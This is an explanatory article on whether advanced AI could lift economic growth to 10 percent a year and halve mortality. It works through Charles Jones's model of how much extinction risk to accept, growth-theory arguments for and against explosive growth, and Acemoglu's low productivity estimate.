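# Could AI raise economic growth to 10 percent a year and halve mortality?

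## Where the two figures come from and what they mean

Predictions of how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will affect living standards vary widely. Some economists expect AI to resemble electricity, which took decades to spread and left the long-run growth rate about where it was. Others expect AI to do research itself and make growth far faster than any rich country has known. Advanced AI might also speed up medical progress and so lengthen lives. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who builds models of long-run growth, supposed that AI might raise economic growth from 2 percent a year to 10 percent and might also cut the yearly death rate in half.

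Jones wanted to know how large a risk of human extinction a society should accept in exchange for AI's benefits, so he needed to assume benefits of a definite size. He chose generous figures for growth and mortality and did not mean them as forecasts. He writes that choosing 10 percent means "giving the benefit of the doubt" to the possibility that AI turns out to be incredibly useful.

He offers little else in support of the number. He notes that some observers think such growth is possible, and he adds one piece of theory. In semi-endogenous growth models, new ideas drive growth but get harder to find, so steady growth requires an ever larger research effort. Going from 2 percent to 10 percent in such a model requires the number of researchers, human or artificial, to grow at least five times as fast as it does now. SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024),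 an article from the Stanford institute where Jones is a senior fellow, attributes the 10 percent to "one of the most optimistic forecasts" but names no forecaster. It also reports his warning that none of his results are predictive or prescriptive.

The mortality figure has even less support. Jones points out that researchers already use AI for protein folding, drug discovery and reading images, and he reasons that an AI able to bring growth to 10 percent would surely produce life-saving inventions too. That argument gives no reason to choose one half over a tenth or nine tenths. Both figures are therefore assumptions that Jones makes to see what follows from them, without claiming they are likely. Elsewhere in the paper, he says openly that his yearly extinction risks of 1 and 2 percent are "completely made up".

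### What grows at 10 percent

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of all final goods and services a country produces in a year, and its growth rate is the yearly percentage increase after adjusting for inflation. Total GDP can rise just because the population grows, so GDP per person is a better measure of living standards. If GDP per person grows by 2 percent a year and the population by 0.5 percent, total GDP grows by about 2.5 percent.

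Jones's 2 and 10 percent are both growth rates per person. His model tracks consumption per person, which rises at the same rate as income in steady growth. Only the 2 percent figure has a long historical record, since US growth per person has averaged about that for 150 years.

Some forecasts of AI's effects concern a different quantity, total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. If a factory doubles its staff and machines and makes twice as much, its TFP is unchanged. If it makes more than twice as much, its TFP has risen, and economists usually measure technical progress by that rise. The distinction matters when comparing forecasts. A percentage point of TFP growth normally brings more than a percentage point of GDP growth, because higher productivity makes it worthwhile to install more capital, which raises output again. In the textbook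 model, which assumes that capital earns a third of all income and grows in step with output, growth in GDP per person equals TFP growth divided by two thirds. Growth of 2 percent a year therefore requires TFP growth of about 1.3 percent, and growth of 10 percent requires about 6.7 percent.

The gap between 2 and 10 looks modest until it compounds. At 2 percent a year, income doubles in 35 years, and after 25 years it is 1.6 times higher. At 10 percent it doubles in 7.3 years, and after 25 years it is 10.8 times higher. An income of $50,000 would grow to about $82,000 in the slower case and to about $542,000 in the faster one. US GDP per person has risen roughly 18-fold since 1870, and an economy growing at 10 percent would match that in about 30 years. Jones himself works with 40 years, over which he gets a 55-fold rise. (He compounds continuously. Compounding once a year gives 45-fold.)

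### What halving mortality means in the model

A mortality rate is the share of people who die in a year, either in a whole population or at a given age. Life expectancy is how long people would live on average if they faced a given year's death rates at every age. Jones uses a simple model in which everyone, whatever their age, has the same 1 percent chance of dying each year. When the risk is constant, life expectancy is one divided by the rate, or 100 years. Halving the rate to 0.5 percent doubles life expectancy to 200 years.

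In Jones's model, the death rate is the same at every age, so a person of 150 is no more likely to die this year than a person of 20. At a death rate of 1 percent a year, 37 percent of newborns reach age 100 and 14 percent reach 200. At 0.5 percent, the shares are 61 and 37 percent. Real death rates climb steeply with age, so halving all of them would add far less than a century to life expectancy. Halving mortality is therefore equivalent to a life expectancy of 200 years only in Jones's model, and the 200-year figure is a much stronger assumption about the real world.

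### Why the pair matters

Jones asks what a social planner would do, meaning an imaginary decision-maker who adds up the welfare of everybody, present and future. The planner can adopt AI or refuse it for good. Adopting it carries a one-time chance that every human dies. If the world survives, growth and mortality move to their new values at once and stay there for ever. The planner adopts AI if the risk of extinction is below a cutoff, which Jones writes as δ*:

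δ* = 1 − (welfare without AI ÷ welfare with AI)

If AI would make the future twice as valuable, for instance, the planner would accept any risk up to 50 percent.

The result then depends on how much welfare people get from extra consumption. Jones uses a standard utility function with one key parameter, the coefficient of risk aversion, which sets how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. Doubling someone's consumption cuts the value of their next dollar to a quarter of what it was if the coefficient is 2, and to an eighth if it is 3.

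To set the scale, he starts from the value that economists put on reducing the risk of death. The usual US figure is around $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left, or $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth roughly six times what a person consumes in it. If a year at today's living standard is given a value of 6, then with risk aversion of 2 the value can't exceed 7, however much people consume. After 25 years, a year of life is worth about 6.4 if the economy grows at 2 percent and about 6.9 if it grows at 10 percent. People in the faster-growing economy are then more than six times as rich as those in the slower one, but 8 percent better off by this measure.

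The value of longer life has no such ceiling, because a second year at today's living standard is worth as much as the first, apart from any discount the planner applies to the future. Here are the cutoffs Jones found in the 2023 paper. He defines a singularity as infinite consumption and assumes it arrives immediately.

| Risk aversion | 10 percent growth | 10 percent growth, mortality halved | Singularity | Singularity, mortality halved |
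|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With risk aversion of 2, a planner would accept an extinction risk of up to 4.9 percent in exchange for 10 percent growth alone, and up to 29 percent if mortality were also halved. With risk aversion of 3, the limits are 1.9 and 26.5 percent. Replacing 10 percent growth with infinite consumption barely changes the limits at either level of risk aversion.

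The arithmetic for risk aversion of 2 is short enough to follow. Write g for the growth rate and m for the mortality rate, and let the planner discount the future at 1 percent a year, net of births. Total welfare per person now alive is then

7 ÷ (0.01 + m) − 1 ÷ (0.01 + m + g)

Without AI, g is 0.02 and m is 0.01, and the sum is 325. Raising g to 0.10 increases the sum only to about 342. Halving m as well increases it to 458. Jones did not print the case in which mortality halves and growth stays at 2 percent, but his formula gives a sum of 438 and a cutoff of about 26 percent. So nearly all of the 29 percent cutoff comes from the mortality assumption, and the 10 percent growth adds about three points.

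*The AI Dilemma Growth vs Existential Risk* (Houlden, 2024), a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, works through a version of the reasoning for a cutoff near 25 percent. With discounting at 1 percent and mortality at 1 percent, the whole future is worth 50 years of life for each person now alive. With mortality at 0.5 percent, it is worth about 67. A certain 50 years is worth about as much as a three-in-four chance of 67, so a planner who cares about little except years of life will accept a risk of up to about one in four. Notes on a lecture that Jones gave in May 2023, from Markus' Academy (2025), a Princeton webinar series, describe the trade as now "lives vs lives", where before it was lives against consumption.

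The exact percentages come from the November 2023 working paper. *American Economic Review: Insights* published a revised version as Jones (2024), *The AI Dilemma*. Jones (2025), *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, summarises the published version in slides and gives a cutoff of "2% or less" for risk aversion of 2 or 3. The working paper had 4.9 and 1.9 percent. Halving mortality still raises the cutoff to about 25 percent, and the argument depends on that increase.

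Other choices in the model change the result much more. Jones's planner treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 10 percent of the population, though Jones concedes that many people would not. The planner also counts the extra people who are alive because fewer have died. harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, let AI raise population growth from 1 to 2 percent a year and tried several ways of valuing a larger population. The acceptable risk ranged from 8 to 52 percent, compared with 30 percent in the original. When Jones changed the discounting to give future generations much more weight, the cutoff for a singularity with halved mortality rose above 90 percent, even with risk aversion of 3.

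Later writers have reached opposite conclusions about the same trade-off. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that a planner with realistic risk aversion would give up a great deal to reduce the danger of extinction, and might prefer not to build the most powerful AI at all if some danger remained. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people already alive, all of whom will otherwise die of something. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, and concludes that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting for these people. A reader who doubts that AI could do much about mortality has reason to doubt that conclusion too, because longer life is a large part of the benefit he weighs against the risk.

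### Possible, likely, and by when

Jones assumed 10 percent growth and halved mortality, so showing that they will not happen would not refute his paper. Anyone who expects either outcome needs a different kind of statement to support that, and the literature contains two kinds that are easy to confuse.

A conditional forecast is a prediction that applies only if something else happens first. For example, Growiec and Prettner argue that if machines come to do every economically valuable task better than people, output growth could rise towards the pace at which computing power accumulates, historically 20 to 30 percent a year. This can be right even if full automation never comes. A plain forecast has no such condition. Houlden cites one from 2021 by the researcher Tom Davidson, who tentatively estimated a 30 percent chance that, before 2100, growth would exceed 30 percent a year for at least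 a decade.

A blog post, Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), compares Jones's fastest scenario, in which growth reaches 13 percent by 2040, with the blogger's own expectation of at least 30 percent by then. Only the blogger's figure is a prediction. The 13 percent comes from Jones's later model, under the assumption that the rapid progress of computer chips spreads to every task. Jones is more cautious about what will actually happen. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) calls faster growth "distinctly possible" and expects tasks that resist automation to slow its arrival.

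For each figure, it helps to ask separately whether it is possible, how likely it is, and by when. A good argument can answer one of these questions without answering the others. For example, someone can show that an economy of machines could grow at 10 percent without giving any reason to expect such an economy this century. Evidence about growth also does not settle any of the three questions for mortality. Jones links the two figures by supposing that one very capable AI would deliver both. That is reasonable in a thought experiment, but a boom in software or robots would not by itself cure heart disease.

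The 2023 model is least helpful on timing, because it assumes that the benefits begin as soon as the planner adopts AI and never stop. If the extinction risk instead comes at the start and both benefits arrive 25 years later, the acceptable risk falls from 29 percent to about 19 percent. For growth alone, it falls from 4.9 percent to a little under 2 percent. These figures use Jones's assumptions, with risk aversion of 2, and set growth at 2 percent and mortality at 1 percent until the benefits arrive.

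## The case that AI could push growth to 10 percent or more

Economists who think AI could raise growth to 10 percent or more mostly rely on standard growth theory. In that theory, two things limit growth in a frontier economy, meaning one that already uses the best available technology and can't grow by copying richer ones. Researchers can find new ideas only so fast, and investment can't produce more workers. AI that could do nearly any job would loosen both limits. Most of the growth figures below therefore apply only if machines take over most or all human work.

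### What 10 percent requires of research

In semi-endogenous growth theory, progress depends on how much research a society does and on how many ideas it has already found. Let A be the stock of ideas, as measured by TFP, and let R be research effort. Then

growth rate of A = constant × R^λ ÷ A^β

The exponent λ is below 1 if extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work, and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. For growth to hold steady, R^λ has to rise as fast as A^β. The growth rate of a power is roughly the exponent times the growth rate of the thing itself, so λ times the growth of R must equal β times the growth of A:

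growth rate of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of R

Long-run growth is thus proportional to the growth rate of research effort and does not depend on its size. Doubling the number of scientists once would speed up progress for a while, but growth would fall back as the easier ideas ran out. Jones's requirement that research effort grow five times as fast as it does now therefore holds for any values of λ and β.

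The ratio λ ÷ β determines how fast that is. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), a review from the research group Epoch AI, gives the best estimate for the whole US economy as about 0.32, from work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. At that ratio, one percent more ideas requires about three percent more research effort. If income per person rises one for one with ideas, as in the simplest models, then growth of 10 percent requires research effort to grow by about 30 percent a year, doubling every 2.6 years. If we also allow for the extra capital that higher productivity attracts, TFP has to grow by only 6.7 percent a year, and research effort by about 21 percent.

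No human workforce could keep up either pace for long. A country can move people into research from other jobs, but eventually it runs out of people to move. Erdil and Besiroglu reckon that the theory therefore caps sustained growth at roughly the fastest rate of population growth, around 3 percent a year. Population growth doesn't limit the supply of computers, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year. If a chip running the right software could stand in for a researcher, the chips alone would expand research effort many times faster than 10 percent growth requires.

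Charles Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, distinguishes partial from full automation of research. If AI takes over some research tasks, people concentrate on the rest, and growth rises only if automation speeds up. He points out that 150 years of automation have not raised the growth rate, so automation at the same pace may only keep growth at 2 percent. A growth explosion becomes possible if AI takes over every research task, because the stock of machines then replaces scientists in his model.

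A chip may be a poor substitute for a scientist, though. Most models treat research effort as a single quantity, so that enough weak researchers always equal one strong one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that, on this assumption, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper calls this implausible and separates the share of research tasks that AI can do at all from how efficiently it does them. More chips help only with the second. Extra researchers also help only if the work can be divided into pieces they can do at the same time, and Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that models are wrong to assume it always can. The essay still concludes that automated research will probably produce a technological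 explosion, but later than those models predict.

### Workers that can be built

The second mechanism needs no new ideas at all. An economy's capital (its machines, buildings and computers) grows when investment exceeds wear and tear. If output keeps pace with capital, then

growth = investment share × output per unit of capital − depreciation

Suppose an economy invests 20 percent of its output and gets 40 cents of output a year from each dollar of capital. Investment then adds 0.20 × 0.40, or 8 percent, to the capital stock each year. If 5 percent of the stock wears out each year, the economy grows 3 percent a year.

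Today that growth can't continue by itself, because output stops keeping pace with capital. A worker's second computer adds less than the first, so output per unit of capital falls as machines accumulate, until investment only replaces what wears out. If machines did all the work, adding machines would also add labour. Twice as many machines would then produce twice as much, and the 3 percent growth would continue indefinitely.

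If 20 percent of output is invested, raising growth from 3 percent to 10 percent requires each dollar of capital to produce 75 cents of output a year instead of 40. If output per dollar of capital stays at 40 cents, the investment share must rise to 37.5 percent. So replacing all human labour isn't enough to reach 10 percent growth. Machine workers must also be cheap relative to what they produce, or people must save far more than they do in most rich countries.

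Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that an AI worker costs about $15,000, based on the price of computing in 2023 and a guess that the human brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second. They take a standard model in which labour earns 70 percent of income, fit it to the US economy of 2019, and assume that investment can buy AI workers as well as ordinary capital. The table below uses their formula, with a fifth of output invested and no depreciation.

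| Cost of one AI worker | What the cost represents | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | Erdil and Besiroglu's central estimate | 30% |
| $72,000 | the most that 10 percent growth allows | 10% |
| $115,000 | the central estimate plus a $100,000 industrial robot | 7% |
| $150,000 | a brain that needs ten times as much computing | 6% |

These numbers are too high because they ignore depreciation, and AI chips don't last long. If the hardware behind AI workers loses 30 percent of its value each year and other capital loses 5 percent, the 30 percent in the first row drops to 7.5 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that investing 40 percent of output, as some East Asian countries have, would restore it. They also expect computing to keep getting cheaper, with its price halving about every two and a half years. Ten years of that would cut the cost of an AI worker sixteenfold and raise growth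 before depreciation about sevenfold, which would far outweigh the other corrections. The calculation is therefore more convincing for an AI that arrives in the 2030s than for one that had arrived in 2023. The economist Robin Hanson reached a similar result in 2001, with growth rising from 4.3 percent to roughly 40 percent a year, the rate at which he assumed computers were improving.

When a population doubles, output can double because the additional people consume the extra goods. Doubling output with a machine workforce would require making the same people richer, which may be harder without better products. Erdil and Besiroglu partly accept this objection, but answer that raising everyone in a country to the living standard of its wealthiest residents would increase output enormously without new technology, if resources allowed it.

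Growth could also reach 10 percent for a few decades without any lasting change in the growth rate. Suppose AI takes over nine tenths of all tasks and supplies them almost without limit, while people do the remaining tenth. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, output ends up 100 times higher if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half. That is growth of 26 percent a year if the rise takes 20 years, or 10 percent a year if it takes 48.

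### How ideas and machines reinforce each other

Better ideas raise output, higher output pays for more machines and more research, and research produces better ideas. Whether this circle speeds up depends on two numbers. Let r be the percentage gain in ideas from one percent more research effort, and let d be the percentage gain in output from one percent more of everything else that investment can buy. If output rises by one percent and the proceeds go back in proportionally, the next round adds r percent through ideas and d percent through machines. Growth accelerates if

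r + d > 1

With r at 0.32, d has to exceed 0.68. Erdil and Besiroglu think d would be near 1 in an economy of machine workers, because doubling every input should roughly double output.

Under the same condition, the boost to growth fades if AI automates research but people still make most goods and services. Investment can then expand only ordinary capital, so d is about a third and the sum is about 0.65. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek's review of the theoretical literature, similarly concludes that fully automating production would sharply raise growth on its own, while automating research would speed up that change but might not be enough to cause it.

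AI research may be an exception, because returns to effort there seem higher than in the economy at large. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a possible feedback loop: as AI systems get better and faster at AI research, they amount to a larger research workforce, which builds still better systems. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which research in one sector raises productivity in others. In one simple simulation, growth becomes unbounded within six years when AI does all software research and only 5 percent of the work in other sectors. They find that bottlenecks don't change this if automation advances fast enough.

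*Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate*, from the think tank Forethought, gives rough odds for three versions of the loop. It gives a 50 percent chance that better software alone would keep AI progress accelerating, 65 percent that better chip designs would, and 80 percent that building more chips would. These odds are judgements, and they aren't independent support for the simulation, because the mathematics behind both comes partly from the same people.

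Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the software loop using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' results on many benchmarks into one score. Algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing needed to reach a given level of ability, has roughly tripled each year. Research inputs have grown at about the same rate, so a one percent increase in AI research effort has produced about one percent more efficiency. Each one-unit rise in the natural logarithm of efficiency (a 2.7-fold improvement) adds about 6.5 points to the index. The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra point makes AI researchers at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 percent, more productive.

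Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Over roughly the same period, the company's engineers came to report that AI made them four times as productive. That works out to 9 percent per point, short of the 15 percent threshold, which would have required a gain of about ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is probably an overestimate. A survey of technical workers by the evaluation group METR found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2 to 4 percent per point. So the loop did not appear to be self-sustaining by mid-2026, but the same economists think the return is rising and don't rule out that it will cross the threshold soon.

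Even a self-sustaining loop in AI research might do little for GDP at first, because AI could keep getting better at improving algorithms without improving as much at nursing, building or management. In Cunningham and colleagues' terms, "narrow" capabilities would accelerate, but not the "broad" ones needed to raise output across the economy.

### Scenarios of 18 and 30 percent

Two well-known models combine these mechanisms and produce growth above 10 percent. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) ranks every task in the economy by how much computing a machine needs to do it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any task a person can.) As computing gets cheaper, AI takes on tasks that need more of it. The outcome then depends on how the hardest tasks are distributed.

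In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek reports that output grows about 2 percent a year if there are always harder tasks for people to move to as machines take over the easier ones. If task difficulty has a ceiling and AI reaches it within 20 years, growth rises to 18 percent a year and wages fall by about 85 percent, according to a summary in Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025). In a third scenario, full automation arrives in five years and output doubles every four years, which is growth of 19 percent a year. Faster automation therefore mainly brings fast growth sooner, rather than raising the eventual rate. The difference between 2 and 18 percent comes from assuming that task difficulty has a ceiling, and no one knows whether it does.

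Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, adds an explicit account of AI development. Investment in chips and research determines how much computing AI developers can use, which in turn determines what share of tasks AI automates. Automation raises output, which funds more investment. Cunningham reports that, with its default settings, the model has world output growing 30 percent a year by 2035.

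The investment behind that figure is hard to believe. The model assumes a single planner who knows how AI will pay off. The planner's best choice for 2025 was to invest about $25 trillion in AI, a large fraction of everything the world produced that year and far more than the world actually spent on AI. Epoch AI presents the model as a source of qualitative insight. Its lead author, Ege Erdil, has written that he does not personally expect US growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years, because he thinks such growth will take longer to arrive and because the model may be wrong. The result is best read as showing what happens if society invests a large share of its output in AI and the investment succeeds.

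### Whether AI can do the research

Both the research mechanism and the feedback loops assume that AI can make discoveries. That assumption now has strong support in mathematics and theoretical computer science, where AI systems proved theorems in 2026 that had been open for decades. It is no longer reasonable to argue that AI can only rearrange what people already know.

But mathematics is unusually well suited to AI. A computer can check a finished proof step by step, and a failed attempt uses only computing time, with no wait for cells to grow or concrete to set. Cunningham and colleagues expect progress to be fastest in fields where a system can test its own answers, and they warn that solutions to old mathematical puzzles could arrive alongside "sluggish progress in less self-contained or messier domains."

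AI research lies in between, with mixed results. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to make code or training runs more efficient, but often fail at complex debugging. When Anthropic compared research decisions, its Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though lines of code are a poor measure of discovery. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run AI coders grew 100-fold in six months. The companies measured most of this themselves, and they sell the products. Still, OpenAI presumably finds its AI coders useful if it gives them so much scarce computing.

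Even software research needs experiments. Epoch AI estimates that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If AI produces ideas for better algorithms faster than the company can test them, the supply of chips will limit progress. A shortage of training data could also limit it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* lists both as limits that could slow the feedback loop.

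In chemistry, engineering or agriculture, experiments also take space, materials and months. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) proposes judging each field by the share of research tasks AI can do, how well it does them, and how much the remaining tasks slow overall progress. For example, if a project spends half its time on thought and half waiting for experiments, an AI that thinks instantly can only double its speed. Better thinking might also reduce the number of experiments a project needs, and people who expect fast growth put much of their hope in this.

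So far, research as a whole shows no acceleration. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) found no visible upturn in US patents per researcher as of May. This is weak evidence against the case for 10 percent growth, because patents trail discoveries by years and the most impressive AI results came later in the year. But the idea that AI able to prove theorems will also invent better batteries is still mostly an extrapolation.

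### Energy, materials and construction time

An economy growing at 10 percent a year becomes about ten times as large in 24 years. Critics doubt that the physical world could support that much growth. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, argue that economic activity is closely tied to energy and material use, and that better technology rarely breaks the link. When a factory becomes more efficient, its owners tend to make and sell more, so total resource use falls by less than expected or even rises.

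Erdil and Besiroglu accept that resources must eventually stop growth and ask how soon. Sunlight delivers about a thousand times as much energy to the Earth as people use. Cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of some 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. If energy and land use had to rise in proportion to output, land would run out first, after output had grown nearly seventyfold. That would take about 44 years at 10 percent annual growth and 16 years at 30 percent. These limits therefore leave room for a few decades of 10 percent growth, though nobody would want all habitable land to be built up.

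That reply doesn't answer much of the objection from O'Neill and colleagues. They are less concerned about running out of sunlight than about the effects of such growth on the climate and living things, and they want governments to cap resource use. A binding cap would end fast growth long before shortages of land or energy would. But a cap is a political choice, and a government that feared falling behind its rivals might well decide against it.

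The speed of construction is the more immediate constraint. If energy use rises with output, growth of 10 percent means doubling the world's power stations, grids and fuel supply every 7.3 years, along with the mines and factories that supply them. Erdil and Besiroglu point to China, which sustained growth of around 10 percent a year and briefly reached about 15 percent, so its buildings, machines and power plants multiplied at roughly the required pace. But this was catch-up growth. A frontier economy has less scope to do what China did, which was to install equipment that other countries had already designed and sell much of its output to richer customers.

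Delays matter because machines that are still under construction produce nothing that anyone can reinvest. Erdil and Besiroglu model this by letting actual investment trail behind the money set aside for it. They conclude that a lag of a few years makes only a minor difference. Their own equations give a larger one:

| Average delay | Growth that would otherwise be 10% | Growth that would otherwise be 30% |
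|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9.2% | 24% |
| 3 years | 8.1% | 19% |
| 10 years | 6.2% | 13% |

If an economy could otherwise grow 30 percent a year, a ten-year delay, which is realistic for some mines and nuclear plants, would keep growth well below that rate but still above 10 percent. The delays are therefore a much better argument against explosive growth than against 10 percent growth, provided that machine workers are as cheap as the optimists suppose.

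Local opposition may lengthen the delays. AI can design a data centre quickly, but it can't easily persuade a town to accept one. In the first three months of 2026, American developers cancelled at least 20 data centre projects because of local opposition, and projects cancelled over three years totalled $85 billion, according to figures from *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

An unforeseen bottleneck might also appear. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that risk from history. Growth has sped up by a factor of about 30 since the first farming societies, and one major bottleneck has appeared in that time, when population growth stopped keeping up with output. From this, a simple statistical rule gives a 40 percent chance that another will appear before growth rises tenfold, and a 32 percent chance that one will appear before it rises fivefold, from 2 percent to 10. One past case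 is weak evidence, and Erdil and Besiroglu settle on a lower figure after looking at land, energy and capital one at a time.

### How likely supporters think it is

The most influential early estimate, 30 percent growth a year, comes from Tom Davidson's 2021 report *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* He argued that in the past, new ideas made it possible to feed more people, who then had more ideas. That loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. AI could restore it, because more ideas would lead to more AI systems, which would produce still more ideas.

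Summaries of Davidson's report differ on what its 30 percent probability refers to. Erdil and Besiroglu describe it as the chance of explosive growth this century if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023) describes it as a chance of more than 30 percent that human-level AI arrives in time for growth to reach 30 percent by 2100. Houlden reports it without any condition. If the figure depends on advanced AI arriving, the overall chance of explosive growth has to be lower, by an amount that depends on how likely such AI is.

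Erdil and Besiroglu are more confident, but their figure is ambiguous in a similar way. In their introduction, they put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. In their conclusion, they call explosive growth "about as likely as not" if AGI arrives this century, which on their scale means between 33 and 66 percent. These statements are consistent only if AGI this century is close to certain.

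They reach this view by estimating how likely each of nine objections is to block explosive growth. They rate five as "unlikely" (10 to 33 percent): regulation, bottlenecks in inputs such as land and energy, slow automation, AI that people can't trust to do as intended, and official statistics that miss the growth. They rate four as "very unlikely" (1 to 10 percent): research that proves harder than expected, a preference for human-made goods, the failure of earlier technologies to speed up growth, and fundamental physical limits.

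On regulation, for instance, they note that England banned the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers took both abroad anyway, and by the 1840s Parliament had given up on the bans. A ban on AI would need lasting cooperation among many governments, each with a strong reason to allow it. However, the English case is a weak precedent for limits on AI use within a country. England was trying to keep a technology for itself, while a country that limits how AI is used in its own hospitals or courts can slow its own growth without other countries' cooperation.

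If the nine objections were independent, and each had the probability in the middle of its range, there would be only a 24 percent chance that none of them would block explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu reject this calculation because they think the objections are likely to succeed or fail together. They argue that if highly capable AI turns out to be very good at solving problems in general, it will overcome many obstacles at once. That is plausible, but it means their estimate of even odds depends heavily on a judgement about what intelligence can achieve, which the growth models don't provide. They also say that high confidence would be a mistake, because the forecast applies economic models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

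All of these odds are for growth of 30 percent a year. Anyone who accepts even odds of growth that fast must give at least even odds to reaching 10 percent at some point, and probably rather higher odds, because slow construction or expensive robots could hold growth between 10 and 30 percent.

In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI system able to build its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60 percent, as Cunningham and colleagues report. Outside forecasters were more cautious in August 2025 about a related question, whether the pace of growth in AI computing power and algorithms would triple by 2029. Experts gave this a 20 percent chance, and forecasters with strong track records gave it 8 percent. Clark's prediction concerns AI research and includes no rate of economic growth. Growth of 10 percent would also require cheap robots, fast construction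 and customers willing to let machines do most of the work.

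## The case that AI adds only a little to growth

The growth rates of 18 and 30 percent in the last section depend on machines taking over nearly all work. Many economists start instead from what AI can already do. They estimate how much it saves on each kind of work, add up the savings across the economy, and look about ten years ahead. Their central estimates range from less than 0.1 to about 1.5 percentage points of extra growth a year. Even the top of that range would raise growth in a frontier economy from 2 percent to about 3.5 percent.

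Other writers accept that AI will keep improving quickly, but doubt that growth will be fast because they expect organisations and laws to change slowly.

### Acemoglu's calculation

The best-known low estimate comes from *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu (2024). It uses Hulten's theorem, which relates cost savings in one activity to total output. If an activity makes up 5 percent of the economy's costs and becomes 10 percent cheaper, the economy can produce about 0.5 percent more with the same labour and capital. Acemoglu therefore estimates AI's effect on output by multiplying the share of GDP that AI will affect by the average cost saving there.

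For the first, Acemoglu uses a study in which GPT-4 rated about 19,000 work tasks by how much of each one AI could do. The ratings allow for software that developers might later build on language models. He counts a task as exposed if AI could do more than half of it, and he weights occupations by their total wages. Exposed tasks make up 20 percent of the wage bill, and he assumes they account for the same share of GDP.

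Firms won't use AI where it costs more than it saves. Acemoglu could find only one estimate of how often AI is profitable to use. It covers computer vision, where firms could profitably automate 23 percent of the exposed tasks within ten years. He applies that figure to all AI, which leaves tasks that account for 4.6 percent of GDP.

The saving per task comes from two experiments. Professionals with ChatGPT finished short writing tasks 40 percent faster, and customer-service agents with an AI assistant resolved queries 14 percent faster. The average is 27 percent. Acemoglu leaves out a third experiment, in which programmers worked 56 percent faster, because the task was a standard one on which the tool had trained extensively. Labour earns 53.5 percent of income in the affected industries, so saving 27 percent of labour costs there saves 14.4 percent of all costs. The whole calculation is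 then

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity (TFP) by 0.66 percent over ten years, which is less than 0.07 percentage points a year. An earlier draft put the gain at 0.71 percent, and many summaries still quote that figure. Capital earns 43 percent of income in his data, and after allowing for extra capital he estimates that GDP will rise by 1.16 percent over the same period.

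Acemoglu considers even this an upper bound. The experiments tested tasks with a clear measure of success, and he expects smaller savings on work such as advising, diagnosing or caring, where AI has no such measure to learn from. He classes 27 percent of exposed work as hard and assumes AI saves 7 percent of the labour cost of that work, half the customer-service figure. These assumptions lower the estimated TFP gain to 0.53 percent. No data support the 7 percent, and he says his assumptions about hard tasks are speculative.

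He also warns that some of what AI adds to GDP could leave people worse off. By his very rough calculation, manipulative advertising, addictive social media and the contest between hackers and security firms add 2 percent to GDP while lowering welfare by the equivalent of 0.7 percent of consumption.

### Changing one input at a time

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put their own inputs into the same formula and get a gain ten times as large. Here are their changes to Acemoglu's figures, made one after another:

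| Change | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 0.66% |
| AI can affect 60% of tasks, up from 20% | 2.0% |
| 50% of those are worth automating, up from 23% | 4.3% |
| AI saves 40% of labour costs, up from 27% | 6.4% |
| Labour's share is 0.57, up from 0.535 | 6.8% |

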